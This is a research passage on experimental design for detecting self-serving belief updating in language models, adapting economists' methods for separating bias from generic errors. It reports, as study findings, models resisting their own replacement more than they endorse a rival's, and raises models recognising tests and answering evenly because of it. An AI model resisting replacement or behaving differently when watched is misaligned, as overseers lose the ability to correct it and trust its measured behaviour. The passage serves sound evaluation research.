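To find where an asymmetry enters, a researcher can ask the same questions in four conditions, with reasoning on or off and with the likelihoods stated or unstated. For example, a prompt might describe a laboratory's report on whether the model or a rival is better. Only the stated version explains that the laboratory identifies the better system 75% of the time, which gives each report a likelihood ratio of 3. The conditions with reasoning on and off should use the same model. *Trust, but Don't Verify*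 left OLMo 3.1 out of its comparison because the versions with and without reasoning are separately trained models.

| Where the asymmetry appears | Likeliest source | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning off only, for stated and unstated likelihoods | Errors in combining the numbers | A bias that the model corrects or hides when it reasons |
| With unstated likelihoods only, in both reasoning modes | The choice of likelihoods | Reports that really differ in strength |
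| With unstated likelihoods and reasoning on only | Written arguments that discount bad news | Real flaws that the model notices only when it reasons |
| With unstated likelihoods and reasoning off only | A hasty judgement of the evidence | Recognition of the test when the model reasons |
| In all four conditions | A tendency to set the stated numbers aside | Reasonable doubts about the stated accuracy |
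| In none | No measurable bias | Recognition of the test in every condition |

None of these patterns is enough to establish self-interest. The researcher also needs a neutral baseline for each condition, such as reports about two unrelated companies. Suppose that, with reasoning on and likelihoods unstated, responsiveness is 0.30 higher for favourable reports about the model than for unfavourable ones. If the matching reports about the two companies produce a difference of 0.20, only 0.10 is left to explain. A researcher who relied instead on a perfect score on urn problems would have attributed the full 0.30 to self-interest.

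An experiment on people suggests another condition that would reveal the choice of likelihoods. In one set of trials in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants receive 25 tokens if the computer selected urn X and 5 if it selected urn Y, whatever they guess. They also see two competing accounts of how informative the evidence is. The payment gives them a reason to hope for urn X but has no bearing on which urn the computer selected.

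A version for language models could include one analyst who says the laboratory is right 90% of the time and another who says 60%. If a model starts at 50% and answers 90% after a favourable report but 40% after an unfavourable one, it has followed the first analyst on good news and the second on bad news. The researcher could also ask the model for its likelihoods, but should do so after it gives its posterior, because asking first changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers.

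### Recognising the test

Reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to recognise that it is in an experiment. Urn problems are textbook exercises, so recognising one is an obvious cue to apply Bayes' rule. A prompt that compares the model with a rival may be just as recognisable as a test of bias, and the model may answer evenly for that reason. The asymmetry would then disappear with reasoning on, just as it would if better arithmetic had removed it.

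Changing the setting is a partial check. Mu and colleagues replaced the cages and balls with ponds and fish, and their main results held, so the models were not just responding to familiar wording. They could still have recognised a probability exercise. For questions about the model itself, a researcher can place the request for a probability inside an ordinary task, such as advising a customer on which system to buy. The model's written reasoning may also mention a test, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. More reasoning can also make a model's choices depend less on the role it has been given, so a balanced response with reasoning on doesn't rule out a bias in the same model with reasoning off.

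## How can one equation separate generic errors from a response to good and bad news?

A researcher can estimate responsiveness separately for favourable and unfavourable signals, using the same equation for trials in which the language model has a stake and trials in which it has none. Conservatism lowers both estimates, so it doesn't create a gap between them. A gap with a neutral cause appears in both sets of trials, so subtracting the gap in the no-stake trials from the gap in the stake trials removes it. Economists have used versions of this method on people for more than a decade, but no published study seems to have applied it to a language model that has a stake in the answer.

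### Splitting responsiveness in two

Suppose the hypothesis is that the model is better than a rival. A laboratory reports which system is better and is right with probability q, so its report has a likelihood ratio of q/(1 − q) in favour of the system it names. Let L be the logarithm of that ratio. Bayes' rule adds L to the log odds of the hypothesis if the report favours the model and subtracts L if it favours the rival.

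Grether's equation has a single weight γ for all the evidence. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, gave good and bad news a weight each:

new log odds = δ × old log odds + γ_fav × L (after a favourable signal) − γ_unf × L (after an unfavourable signal) + random error

Only one of the two L terms applies to any one signal. The two γs are valence terms, meaning coefficients that let responsiveness depend on whether the news is good or bad. A regression finds the values of δ, γ_fav and γ_unf that bring the equation's predictions closest to the model's answers. (Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log odds and need separate treatment.)

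| Pattern | Parameter values |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | δ, γ_fav and γ_unf all equal 1 |
| Conservatism | γ_fav and γ_unf both below 1 |
| Base-rate neglect | δ below 1 |
| Confirmation bias | δ above 1 |
| Self-serving asymmetry | γ_fav above γ_unf, by more than in matched trials without a stake |

A model can show several of these patterns at once. The entry for confirmation bias is only a rough guide, because a model can favour signals that agree with its current belief even when δ is below 1. In an experiment Benjamin describes, Gary Charness and Chetan Dave added separate terms for signals that agreed and disagreed with a person's current belief. Participants neglected base rates but still responded more to signals that agreed with their beliefs.

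The starting probabilities need to lie on both sides of 50%, because confirmation bias can look self-serving in a model that already rates itself above its rival. Varying them also lets the regression separate δ from the γs. If every trial started at 70% with equally strong reports, the researcher would have two average answers and three unknown parameters, and many combinations would fit equally well. If every trial started at 50%, the old log odds would be zero and δ would drop out of the equation, so the researcher could estimate both γs but not base-rate neglect.

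### A worked example

Suppose the laboratory is right 80% of the time and the model starts at 50%. L is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In neutral trials the model has a γ of 0.70, which happens to be the average that Benjamin calculates for people who see a single signal. After a report in favour of one system, its log odds rise by 0.70 × 1.39 = 0.97, so it answers 72.5% when Bayes' rule requires 80%. Now give the model a stake, with a γ_fav of 0.80 and a γ_unf of 0.55:

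| | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 80% | 20% |
| The model without a stake (γ = 0.70) | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| The model with a stake | 75.2% | 31.8% |

The model's responsiveness to bad news is 0.45 below the Bayesian value of 1. Of this shortfall, 0.30 is generic, because the model makes the same error without a stake, leaving 0.15. Its responsiveness to good news is only 0.20 below 1, which is 0.10 higher than without a stake. The 0.15 for bad news and the 0.10 for good news add up to the gap of 0.25 between γ_fav and γ_unf.

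The neutral trials should show the model as many signals at a time as the trials with a stake. Benjamin's average of 0.70 for single signals is much higher than his average of 0.20 across all urn experiments, because people underreact more when they see many signals at once. A baseline taken from batches of signals would therefore give the wrong γ for single signals.

A constant lean in the model's own favour could also produce the answers in the table. If the model had a γ of 0.675 for both kinds of report but added 0.17 to its log odds in its own favour every time, it would again answer 75.2% and 31.8%. A report from a laboratory that is right half the time would separate the two explanations. Bayes' rule requires no change after such a report, and the valence terms have no effect because L is zero, but a model with the constant lean would move from 50% to 54%. If the lean appears only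 when the model has a stake, it may well be self-serving, but it does not show that the model responds more strongly to good news.

### Subtracting the gap that appears without a stake

In the example, the model treated both kinds of report alike when it had no stake. A real model may not, perhaps because one report is more persuasively worded. The quantity to estimate is therefore a difference in differences:

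(γ_fav − γ_unf with a stake) − (γ_fav − γ_unf without a stake)

When the model has no stake, neither report is good news, so each keeps its label from the matching trials in which the model has one. For example, if the report in favour of system A is labelled favourable when the model is system A, it is also labelled favourable when A and B are both unrelated to the model. In the worked example the neutral gap is zero, so the full 0.25 remains.

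The IQ experiment by Mobius and colleagues shows how much this subtraction can matter. In their main sample of 656 students, who had all updated at least once and never in the wrong direction, responsiveness was 0.37 to good news about their IQ scores and 0.29 to bad news. The lower figures given earlier include everyone. Leaving out wrong-way updates tends to raise both γs because it removes the lowest values. A simpler check also suggested a stronger response to good news. Among the 224 students who received two good and two bad signals, which should have cancelled out, confidence rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

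Some of the students did the robot version of the task a month later. The table compares the two tasks for students who saw the same sequence of signals in both and met the same conditions as the main sample.

| | Own score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to good news | 0.426 | 0.788 |
| Responsiveness to bad news | 0.330 | 0.686 |
| Difference | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Ratio | 1.29 | 1.15 |

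Having a stake lowered the students' responsiveness by about 0.36 for both good and bad news, so the difference in differences is about zero. The researchers compare ratios instead and conclude that the asymmetry was smaller for the robot. Benjamin, who cites a 2014 revision of the paper, reports no asymmetry for the robot. In the 2011 version, neither the robot gap nor the gap for the students' own scores in this small group was statistically significant. With everyone included, the gap was larger for the robot (0.155) than for the students' own scores (0.091).

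These results can't settle whether self-interest caused the asymmetry in the main sample. The comparison uses only 160 updates, and the standard errors on the two changes in responsiveness are 0.16 and 0.12, both larger than the gap itself. Researchers should test the difference in differences directly, because a significant gap with a stake and a non-significant gap without one don't establish that the gaps differ. They should also choose between differences and ratios in advance, since the two can disagree when a stake changes overall responsiveness.

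Mobius and colleagues argue that people with a stake in a belief should respond less to news overall, as well as favor good news over bad. In their theory, people enjoy thinking well of themselves but also need accurate beliefs to make good decisions. Discounting bad news keeps their confidence high, but it also makes a less able person more likely to attempt something too difficult. Responding less to all news reduces that risk. A model with a stake could likewise respond less to good news than it does in neutral trials and still have a self-serving asymmetry, as long as its response to bad news falls further.

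### Barron's urns

Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, tested 222 people in London and Berlin with a design that researchers can adapt for models. Urn A held five blue balls and three red, and urn B held the reverse. In each of five rounds, a virtual die selected one urn. The probability of selecting urn A was 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 or 5/6, in random order across rounds, and participants knew the probability for each round. They then saw five draws and estimated the probability of urn A before the first draw and after each one, so each person gave 30 answers. Every ball had a likelihood ratio of 5/3, so L was 0.51.

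The three groups differed only in their stakes. One group received £0.10 whichever urn the die had selected. The other two received £10 for urn A and £0.10 for urn B, which made every blue ball good news. All the groups could also earn money for accurate answers.

People who are paid for accuracy may use their answers as insurance. Someone who will receive £10 if the urn is A can understate the probability of A to get a larger accuracy payment if the urn is B. Barron measured this by asking participants about 20 events with known probabilities under the same payments. If someone answered 65% for an event with a 75% chance, Barron could correct that person's other answers accordingly. One of the two groups with unequal stakes saw the bonus and the accuracy payment combined in a single table, which made the insurance easier to notice, and its uncorrected answers for urn A were lower than the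 other group's. After correction, the two groups' answers were similar. A prompt that offers a model points both for an outcome and for accuracy could create the same incentive, and asking the model about events with known probabilities under the same scoring would reveal it.

These estimates come from the corrected answers. The last four rows use instrumental variables, a method that deals with noise in people's earlier answers.

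| | Equal stakes | Unequal stakes, payments combined | Unequal stakes, payments separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ, ordinary regression | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| δ, instrumental variables | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| γ for blue balls | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| γ for red balls | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gap | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and average updating was close to Bayes' rule in all three groups. Subtracting the equal-stakes gap from the other two gives differences in differences of −0.03 and +0.10. Barron found no evidence of asymmetric updating, but the p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.07 to 0.09 on the gaps, so the test could have missed an asymmetry as large as the one in the IQ experiment.

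An average of zero could also result from optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out, so Barron fitted the equation to each person separately. Individual γs ranged from about 0 to 3.5, but most people's gaps were close to zero. The spread of gaps was similar whether or not people had a stake. Researchers who test several language models should likewise fit the equation to each model separately.

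Participants in this experiment had only money at stake, while those in the IQ experiment also had their view of themselves at stake. Barron's result therefore doesn't contradict findings of asymmetric updating about intelligence or beauty. The corresponding difference for a model is between being awarded points if a particular urn is selected and being asked whether it is better than a rival. A model might update evenly in the first case but not in the second.

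### Noise in the earlier belief

Ordinary regression gave a δ of about 0.9 in Barron's data, which looks like mild base-rate neglect. Instrumental variables gave 0.99, so the apparent neglect came from the statistical method. After the first draw, the "old log odds" in the equation are the participant's previous answer, which is a noisy record of what the person believed. Suppose someone believes 75% but types 80%. The next answer builds on 75%, so less of the 80% seems to carry over than should. Across many answers, this lowers the estimate of δ, roughly as follows:

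estimated δ = true δ × variance of beliefs / (variance of beliefs + variance of noise)

If the noise has a tenth of the variance of the beliefs, someone with a true δ of 1 will appear to have a δ of 0.91. Differences between people can instead push the estimate up. A person who responds strongly to early draws reaches a more extreme belief and then responds strongly again, which makes the earlier belief seem to matter more than it does. Economists call both problems endogeneity, meaning the earlier belief is correlated with the regression's error term.

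Barron solved this by calculating the belief Bayes' rule implied at each point, given the assigned prior and the draws so far. That belief predicts a participant's previous answer but is unrelated to slips in typing it, so Barron used it to predict the previous answer and put the prediction into the equation in place of the answer. Mobius and colleagues had no assigned priors, so they used which of nine IQ test versions each student had been randomly given. The harder versions lowered students' confidence for reasons unrelated to noise in their answers.

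Endogeneity can also create a false self-serving asymmetry. Suppose a model has a true δ of 1 and a γ of 0.70 for both good and bad news, and its starting belief averages 80%, or 1.39 in log odds. If noise lowers the estimate of δ to 0.9, the equation's starting point for each update is 0.14 too low on average. The regression compensates by raising γ_fav and lowering γ_unf. With an L of 1.39, the estimates become 0.80 and 0.60, a false gap of 0.20. If the starting belief averaged 20%, the estimate would be higher for bad news instead.

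In Barron's study, priors were balanced around 50%, and changing the estimation method barely affected the γs. In the full sample of Mobius and colleagues, however, using instrumental variables raised δ from 0.89 to 0.98 and widened the gap between responses to good and bad news from 0.05 to 0.10.

Language models allow a simpler solution. The researcher can open a new conversation for every trial, state the prior in the prompt and show one signal. Because the researcher chose the old log odds, they contain no noise, and ordinary regression is enough. Mu and colleagues set the prior this way in the bingo-cage task. To study a second or third signal, the researcher can start another conversation and state an updated prior instead of using the model's last answer.

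This works only if the model accepts the stated prior. A mistaken starting point can make balanced updating look lopsided. In the worked example, starting from 60% instead of 50% would raise the model's measured γ_fav by 0.29 and lower its γ_unf by 0.29. Some trials should therefore leave out the report and ask only for the probability. If the average answer differs from the stated prior, the researcher can use that average as the old log odds. The same approach works for questions where no prior can plausibly be assigned, because averaging ten independent answers cuts the noise variance to a tenth.

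The researcher also needs to assign the signals at random. In an IQ experiment, more able people receive more good news, so if they also update differently, comparing responses to good and bad news partly means comparing different people. The same would happen if a researcher pooled several models and showed each its real test results, because stronger models would receive more favourable reports.

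### Comparing answers without the equation

All of these estimates assume that updating follows the equation at least approximately. Barron also ran a test that doesn't need this assumption, which compares people's answers after exactly the same information. It uses only the first draw in each round, in two ways:

- **Between groups.** Everyone in the comparison has the same prior and sees the same ball, such as a prior of one-sixth for urn A and then a blue ball. If stakes don't matter, the groups with equal and unequal stakes should give the same answers on average.
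- **Within a group.** A prior of one-sixth for urn A followed by a blue ball is the mirror image of a prior of five-sixths followed by a red ball. The probability for urn A in the first case should equal the probability for urn B in the second.

None of the 45 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce about two significant results on average if stakes had no effect. A person could be conservative, neglect base rates or follow no recognisable formula and still pass both tests, as long as their errors were the same in both directions and did not depend on the stakes.

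The model in the worked example would fail, because it gives itself a 75.2% chance of being better after a favourable report but gives the rival only a 68.2% chance after an unfavourable one. Without a stake, both figures are 72.5%. These comparisons are a good first analysis for an experiment on models because readers can check them without trusting a regression. The regression is still useful, because the comparisons don't show how much of an error is generic and each uses only a small part of the data.

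### The nearest studies of language models

The closest published work fits separate terms for good and bad outcomes to a model's choices. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early Claude model, Claude v1.3, play pairs of slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. They assumed that the model kept an estimate of each machine's value and updated it after every play:

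new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

The learning rate that best explained the model's choices was 0.87 when a payout was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. If the model valued a machine at 25 cents, a win would raise the value to about 47 cents, but a loss would lower it only to about 23 cents. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, measures optimism as the difference between two such rates.

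Two variations suggest that the asymmetry depended on the model's own choice rather than on good news as such. When the model also learned what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, it responded more to bad outcomes than to good ones for that machine. This pattern and the stronger response to good outcomes for the chosen machine both support the choice the model had already made, so confirmation bias explains them more simply than optimism does. When the prompt said that someone else was choosing the machines, the asymmetry disappeared.

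This last condition resembles a neutral baseline, but the study can't provide the valence terms for a model's beliefs. Schubert and colleagues inferred the learning rates from choices rather than asking for probabilities, and they compared the two rates with each other rather than with Bayes' rule. Simple agents that they trained to earn as much as possible on such tasks developed the same asymmetries, so the pattern may be a good strategy for those tasks.

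In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming tasks in turn. Before deciding whether to accept a task, the model estimated the probability that it would succeed. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do. All the models remained overconfident after nine offers, although some lowered their estimates along the way.

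That could mean that the models discounted their failures, but a model that began at 80% and ignored both successes and failures would also remain overconfident. The study doesn't estimate the two responses separately. Doing so from its data would be difficult because one success or failure has no stated likelihood ratio for the next task, and models saw results only for the work they accepted.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a neutral condition but studies decisions rather than beliefs. Models considered whether a better system should replace the one in use, playing the current system, its possible replacement or a neutral arbiter. Four of the models recommended the switch almost as soon as the new system performed better when they played the replacement, but resisted until the new system's advantage was very large when they played the current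 system. Decisions in the neutral role were close to those in the replacement role, so the bias appeared mainly when models played the system under threat. However, a model could interpret the evidence the same way in every role and still require a larger advantage before agreeing to be replaced.

A researcher running the missing experiment can first check that the method detects a bias of known size. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* found that large models can follow Grether's equation with specified weights when a prompt tells them to, though small models often can't. The researcher could instruct a large model to use a γ_fav of 0.80 and a γ_unf of 0.55, run the full experiment and see whether the regression returns those values. If the regression returns a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.25, finding no asymmetry in the uninstructed model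 would be weak evidence that it has none.

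## How can the probability scale produce a false asymmetry?

A perfectly Bayesian model can look biased when a researcher compares its updates in percentage points, and a common correction can reverse the apparent bias instead of removing it. Measuring updates in log odds avoids this problem when the model reports exact probabilities. But models round, hedge and sometimes answer 0% or 100%, which creates false asymmetries even in log odds.

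### Points, headroom and log odds

Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a probability of 30% and receives a signal with a likelihood ratio of 4 in its favor. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 63.2%. An equally strong signal against the hypothesis lowers it to 9.7%. The probability rises by 33 points in the first case but falls by only 20 in the second, so a model that follows Bayes' rule appears to give more weight to evidence for the hypothesis.

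Dividing each move by the room available in that direction, or headroom, still produces a false asymmetry. The model had 70 points of headroom above its starting point and 30 below, so the upward move covers 0.47 of its headroom and the downward move 0.68. The model therefore seems to prefer evidence against the hypothesis, even though it made no error. In log odds, both steps have a size of 1.39, which correctly shows no asymmetry.

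How misleading each measure is depends on the strength of the evidence. This table gives the correct updates from 30%:

| Likelihood ratio | Upward move (points) | Downward move (points) | Upward share of room | Downward share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 33 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 68 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Measuring updates in percentage points is nearly fair when evidence is very weak, and dividing them by headroom is nearly fair when evidence is overwhelming. Most experiments use evidence in between, where neither method is fair. Dividing by headroom distorts the comparison most when evidence is weak, so this correction may have produced the small reversal that Zeng and Zhang found for subtle changes in their clinical study.

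Both measures can also hide a real bias. Suppose upward is the favourable direction, and a model has a γ of 1 for favourable signals and 0.6 for unfavourable ones. From 30%, a likelihood ratio of 4 moves it up to 63.2% or down to 15.7%. These moves cover 0.47 of the room above and 0.48 of the room below, so the model looks even-handed after the headroom correction despite its strong bias. A model with the opposite bias, with a γ of 0.62 upwards and 1 downwards, would move about 20 percentage points in either direction and look even-handed without the correction.

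### The dispute over optimism in people

The debate over whether people update optimistically is largely about this problem. *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* (Marks and Baines, 2017) describes the task that Sharot and colleagues introduced in 2011. Participants estimate their own risk of a misfortune, see how often it happens to people like them, and estimate their risk again. That rate counts as good news if it is lower than the first estimate and as bad news if it is higher. The update is the difference between the two estimates in percentage points.

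In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that the stronger response to good news was a statistical artefact. People may have reasons to think their own risk differs from the average. For example, someone's odds of a misfortune might be half the average person's. If they thought the average risk was 40% and learn that it is 30%, their estimate of their own risk should fall from 25.0% to 17.6%, or 7.4 points. If they thought the average was 20% and learn that it is 30%, their estimate should rise from 11.1% to 17.6%, or 6.5 points. They misjudged the average by 10 points both times, but correct reasoning changes their estimate more after the good news.

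Shah and colleagues ran five experiments and found no optimistic updating. When they used positive events, people responded more to bad news than to good news. A lower probability is good news about a misfortune but bad news about a positive event, so an artefact that favours downward updates would produce this reversal.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the simulations assumed unrealistic people. In one simulation, 93% of the people thought they were less at risk than average. If the person in the example had double the average odds instead of half, the correct updates would be 11.0 points for good news and 12.8 for bad, which would look pessimistic. Among Garrett and Sharot's own participants, the ratio of personal odds to average odds had a mean of 1.12, but a mean is a poor summary of ratios, since 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite but average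 1.25. A better figure comes from Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, whose participants rated their own risk below average in 56% of trials, still far from the simulation's 93%.

Garrett and Sharot also offered an explanation for the reversal with positive events. Most of the true rates in two of the experiments by Shah and colleagues were below 50%. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who chose a first estimate at random between 0% and 100%, saw the true rate, and then chose a second estimate at random between their first estimate and the true rate. If the true rate is 30%, first estimates above it are 35 points too high on average, while those below it are only 15 points too low. The simulated people therefore lower their estimates by more than they raise them, even though they have no preference for good or bad news.

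All 1,000 simulated studies that used Shah and colleagues' rates found a significant asymmetry, which looked optimistic for misfortunes and pessimistic for positive events. When the rates were centred on 50%, only 5% of studies found one, as expected by chance. Real participants had faced the same imbalance. Marks and Baines calculate that, across the five experiments, bad news about positive events differed from the first estimate by an average of 13.6 points, and good news by only 7.3.

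To avoid the skew, Garrett and Sharot gave 142 people a set of everyday events whose true rates centred on 50%. For negative events, the average update was 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For positive events, it was 8.7 points after good news and 7.8 after bad news. A general tendency to move downwards can't explain both results, so this is the strongest evidence for an optimistic bias, although the gap for positive events is less than one point.

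Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also calculated how much a Bayesian would have updated from each participant's own estimates. The Bayesian updates averaged 11.0 points for good news and 12.0 for bad, while the 27 participants' updates averaged 7.5 and 6.5. The scale made participants look less optimistic in this experiment, so comparing them with the Bayesian widened the gap in favor of good news from 1.1 points to 2.0. But *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision*, which also compares people with Bayes' rule, found pessimism more often than optimism.

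In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) used neutral events to remove the motive instead of correcting the scale. They still found an asymmetry in three experiments with 300 people, although the results varied between samples and methods of analysis. This doesn't show that every earlier asymmetry arose without a motive. Garrett and Sharot pointed out in 2023 that the true rates in these experiments averaged about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100, the kind of skew they had warned about.

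Garrett and Sharot's replication used true rates from 10% to 70% and accepted answers from 3% to 77%, so both ranges centred on 40%. The asymmetry in percentage points disappeared. But when they divided the same people's updates by the Bayesian ones, an asymmetry appeared in the opposite direction. The median participant made 0.46 of the Bayesian update when the true rate was lower than expected and 0.67 when it was higher. The replication supports Garrett and Sharot's explanation of the original result, but also Burton and colleagues' complaint that the answer depends on the analysis.

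### Drift towards the middle

Working in log odds doesn't remove the false asymmetry if a model moves its answers towards 50%. Suppose the hypothesis is that a rival is better than the model, the prompt states a prior of 80%, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 2. The correct answers are 88.9% after a report favouring the rival and 66.7% after a report favouring the model. A cautious model might calculate both correctly and then move each answer a fifth of the way to 50%, reporting 81.1% and 63.3%.

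In log odds, this model seems to make 10% of the correct update on bad news and 121% on good news. If its stated prior were 20%, the two figures would swap, and the same caution would look like pessimism about itself. A regression with a δ term accounts for much of this drift if the priors vary, but a simple comparison of average updates does not account for any of it.

Random errors can also produce a false asymmetry near the ends of the scale. Suppose a model's belief is 95% and its answers are off by 10 points, equally often in either direction. It can report 85% but not 105%. If it reports 100% instead, its answers average 92.5% rather than 95%.

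Selecting questions by the model's first answer causes another kind of drift. If a researcher keeps only the questions on which the model answered above 80%, some of those answers will have been high by chance, so the second answers will be lower on average even if the model receives no evidence. This regression to the mean pulls them towards the model's usual answer, which may not be 50%. A researcher can measure the drift by asking the same questions twice with no report in between.

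Models sometimes give probabilities near 0% or 100%. In one of the set-ups Jhang used to compare "you learned" with "someone said", at least 39% of the direct answers were within five percentage points of either extreme. If a model's prior is already 100%, a supporting signal can't raise it, so the researcher can't tell whether the signal had any effect.

### Rounding and certainty

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people treat multiples of five as round numbers and understand them as approximations. Jhang cites earlier research which found that models also mostly state their confidence in multiples of five. These five-point steps are uneven in log odds. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, but going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

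Rounding alone can create a large asymmetry. Suppose a model initially gives a 90% probability that a rival is better, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct answers are 97.3% after bad news and 69.2% after good news. If the model rounds to the nearest 5%, it reports 95% and 70%. Its measured responsiveness is then 0.54 for bad news and 0.97 for good news, even though it calculated both answers correctly. With a likelihood ratio of 5, the correct answer after bad news would be 97.8%, which rounds to 100% and has no finite log odds.

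*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* used language models to repeat a 2019 set of experiments on people. In one task, a man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant, and the models learn that one of them recently spoke to air traffic control. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each gave 840 responses. The researchers calculated likelihood ratios from the models' own estimates of how many pilots and flight attendants speak to air traffic control. Certainty was the normal result in this task, because 99.0% of GPT-4o's ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite.

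Only about 8 of GPT-4o's responses and 37 of Claude's therefore had a usable ratio. In the rest, Bayes' rule required a posterior of 100%, so the models could err only by answering too low. An answer of 97% is 3 percentage points too low, but infinitely too low in log odds. The researchers switched to rank tests, which use only the order of the answers and so are less affected by extreme values. These tests can show that answers fall below the Bayesian ones, but they can't estimate γ. Both models are old, and current ones may give probabilities of 0% or 100% less often.

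Leaving out answers of 0% and 100% creates a new asymmetry. A model that starts at 90% will reach 100% far more often than 0%, so the analysis loses its strongest responses to news that raises its estimate but keeps its responses to news that lowers it.

Another option is to cap extreme answers before taking log odds. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, raised answers below 0.5% to 0.5% and lowered answers above 99.5% to 99.5%. The choice of limit matters when answers of 100% are common. A move from 90% to 100% counts as a step of 2.4 in log odds with an upper limit of 99%, 3.1 with 99.5% and 4.7 with 99.9%. The correct answers in that study ranged from 8% to 87%, so an accurate model would never have reached the limits.

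### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is to mirror the priors around 50%. If half the trials start at 30% and half at 70%, correct updates with a likelihood ratio of 4 average 27 points in each direction. The headroom shares also balance, as do the effects of rounding and hedging if the model does both symmetrically. Barron could mirror the priors because a die roll determined them. A model's prior about itself is harder to set. If the model gives itself a 90% chance of being better than a rival, the mirrored trials need a prompt that convinces it to start at 10%, and the reason given may change how it reads the next report. The balance also fails if the researcher drops more answers from one half than from the other.

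Censored regression can use answers at the ends of the scale. It treats 100% as an underlying answer above some limit, such as 97.5% for a model that rounds to the nearest five. A related version, interval regression, treats 95% as anything from 92.5% to 97.5%. The regression then finds the values of δ and the two γs that make all the reported answers most probable. This requires an assumption about the shape of the random errors, which matters more as extreme answers become more common. The method also assumes that 100% is a rounded number. A model that puts the chance of a flight attendant speaking to air traffic control at exactly zero may not be rounding, and in that case there is no finite likelihood ratio for any regression to recover.

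A different response format can reduce rounding in the model's answers. The researcher might ask in how many of 10,000 similar cases the hypothesis would be true, which lets the model answer 9,730 instead of rounding to 95%. The researcher could also ask for odds, such as 36 to 1, which have no upper limit, though a model might confuse odds for a hypothesis with odds against it.

New formats can also change the errors the researcher wants to measure. When Jhang had models answer on scales with a maximum below 100, they repeated numbers from the question less often, but their answers were further from Bayes' rule. Asking for five weighted estimates, which reduces extreme answers, raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error on base-rate problems by about one point and slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's. Jhang also stated some problems as counts out of 10,000, but this also shortened the calculation.

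The most general check is to run a simulated agent with no self-interest through the whole analysis:

1. Give the agent the priors and signals from the real experiment, and the same γ for good and bad news.
2. Add the δ, random errors, hedging and rounding that the model shows in neutral trials.
3. Apply the same exclusions, limits and regression as for the model's real answers.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and record the gap between γ_fav and γ_unf each time.

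Any average gap comes from the method. The model that rounded its answers from 90%, for example, would produce a gap of 0.43 with no self-interest. The result of this check depends on what the researcher assumes about the agent, a weakness that Garrett and Sharot also found in the simulations by Shah and colleagues. Garrett and Sharot's own simulated people, who chose numbers at random, weren't Bayesian either. A researcher should therefore try several agents that fit the neutral data. If their gaps range from −0.05 to 0.20, self-interest isn't needed to explain a gap of 0.15 in the real experiment.

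## How can good and bad news be made equally strong?

Researchers can make good and bad news equally strong by using the same report for both and swapping the names in it, or by telling the language model how often a source is wrong in each direction. The likelihood ratios must be equal, because otherwise an agent with no stake can seem self-serving, even when the researcher knows both ratios exactly and measures every update in log odds. Equal ratios are not sufficient, though, because people and models can respond differently to equally informative evidence when its form changes.

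### Strength and weight

In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as the proportion of heads in a series of coin spins or the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Weight is how much evidence there is or how reliable it is, such as the number of spins or the credibility of the letter's writer. They argued that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight.

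*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) includes an early manuscript of that work. In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw samples of heads and tails and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. All four samples in this table have five more heads than tails, so Bayes' rule gives 88% for each.

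| Sample | Proportion of heads | Median answer | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 100% | 92.5% | 1.24 |
| 7 heads, 2 tails | 78% | 77% | 0.60 |
| 11 heads, 6 tails | 65% | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 58% | 60% | 0.20 |

Except for the smallest sample, the students' answers were close to the proportion of heads. Across all the samples, the proportion influenced their answers nearly six times as much as the sample size did, although Bayes' rule gives the two equal influence on the scale the researchers used.

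Suppose a model wins all five tests in one comparison with a rival, and the rival wins 19 of 33 tests in another. If the better system wins each test 60% of the time, the two results are equally informative. A reader with no preference for either system who responded as the students did would still have a γ of 1.24 for the model's good news and 0.20 for its bad news. A fair comparison therefore has to match both the winner's share of tests and the number of tests.

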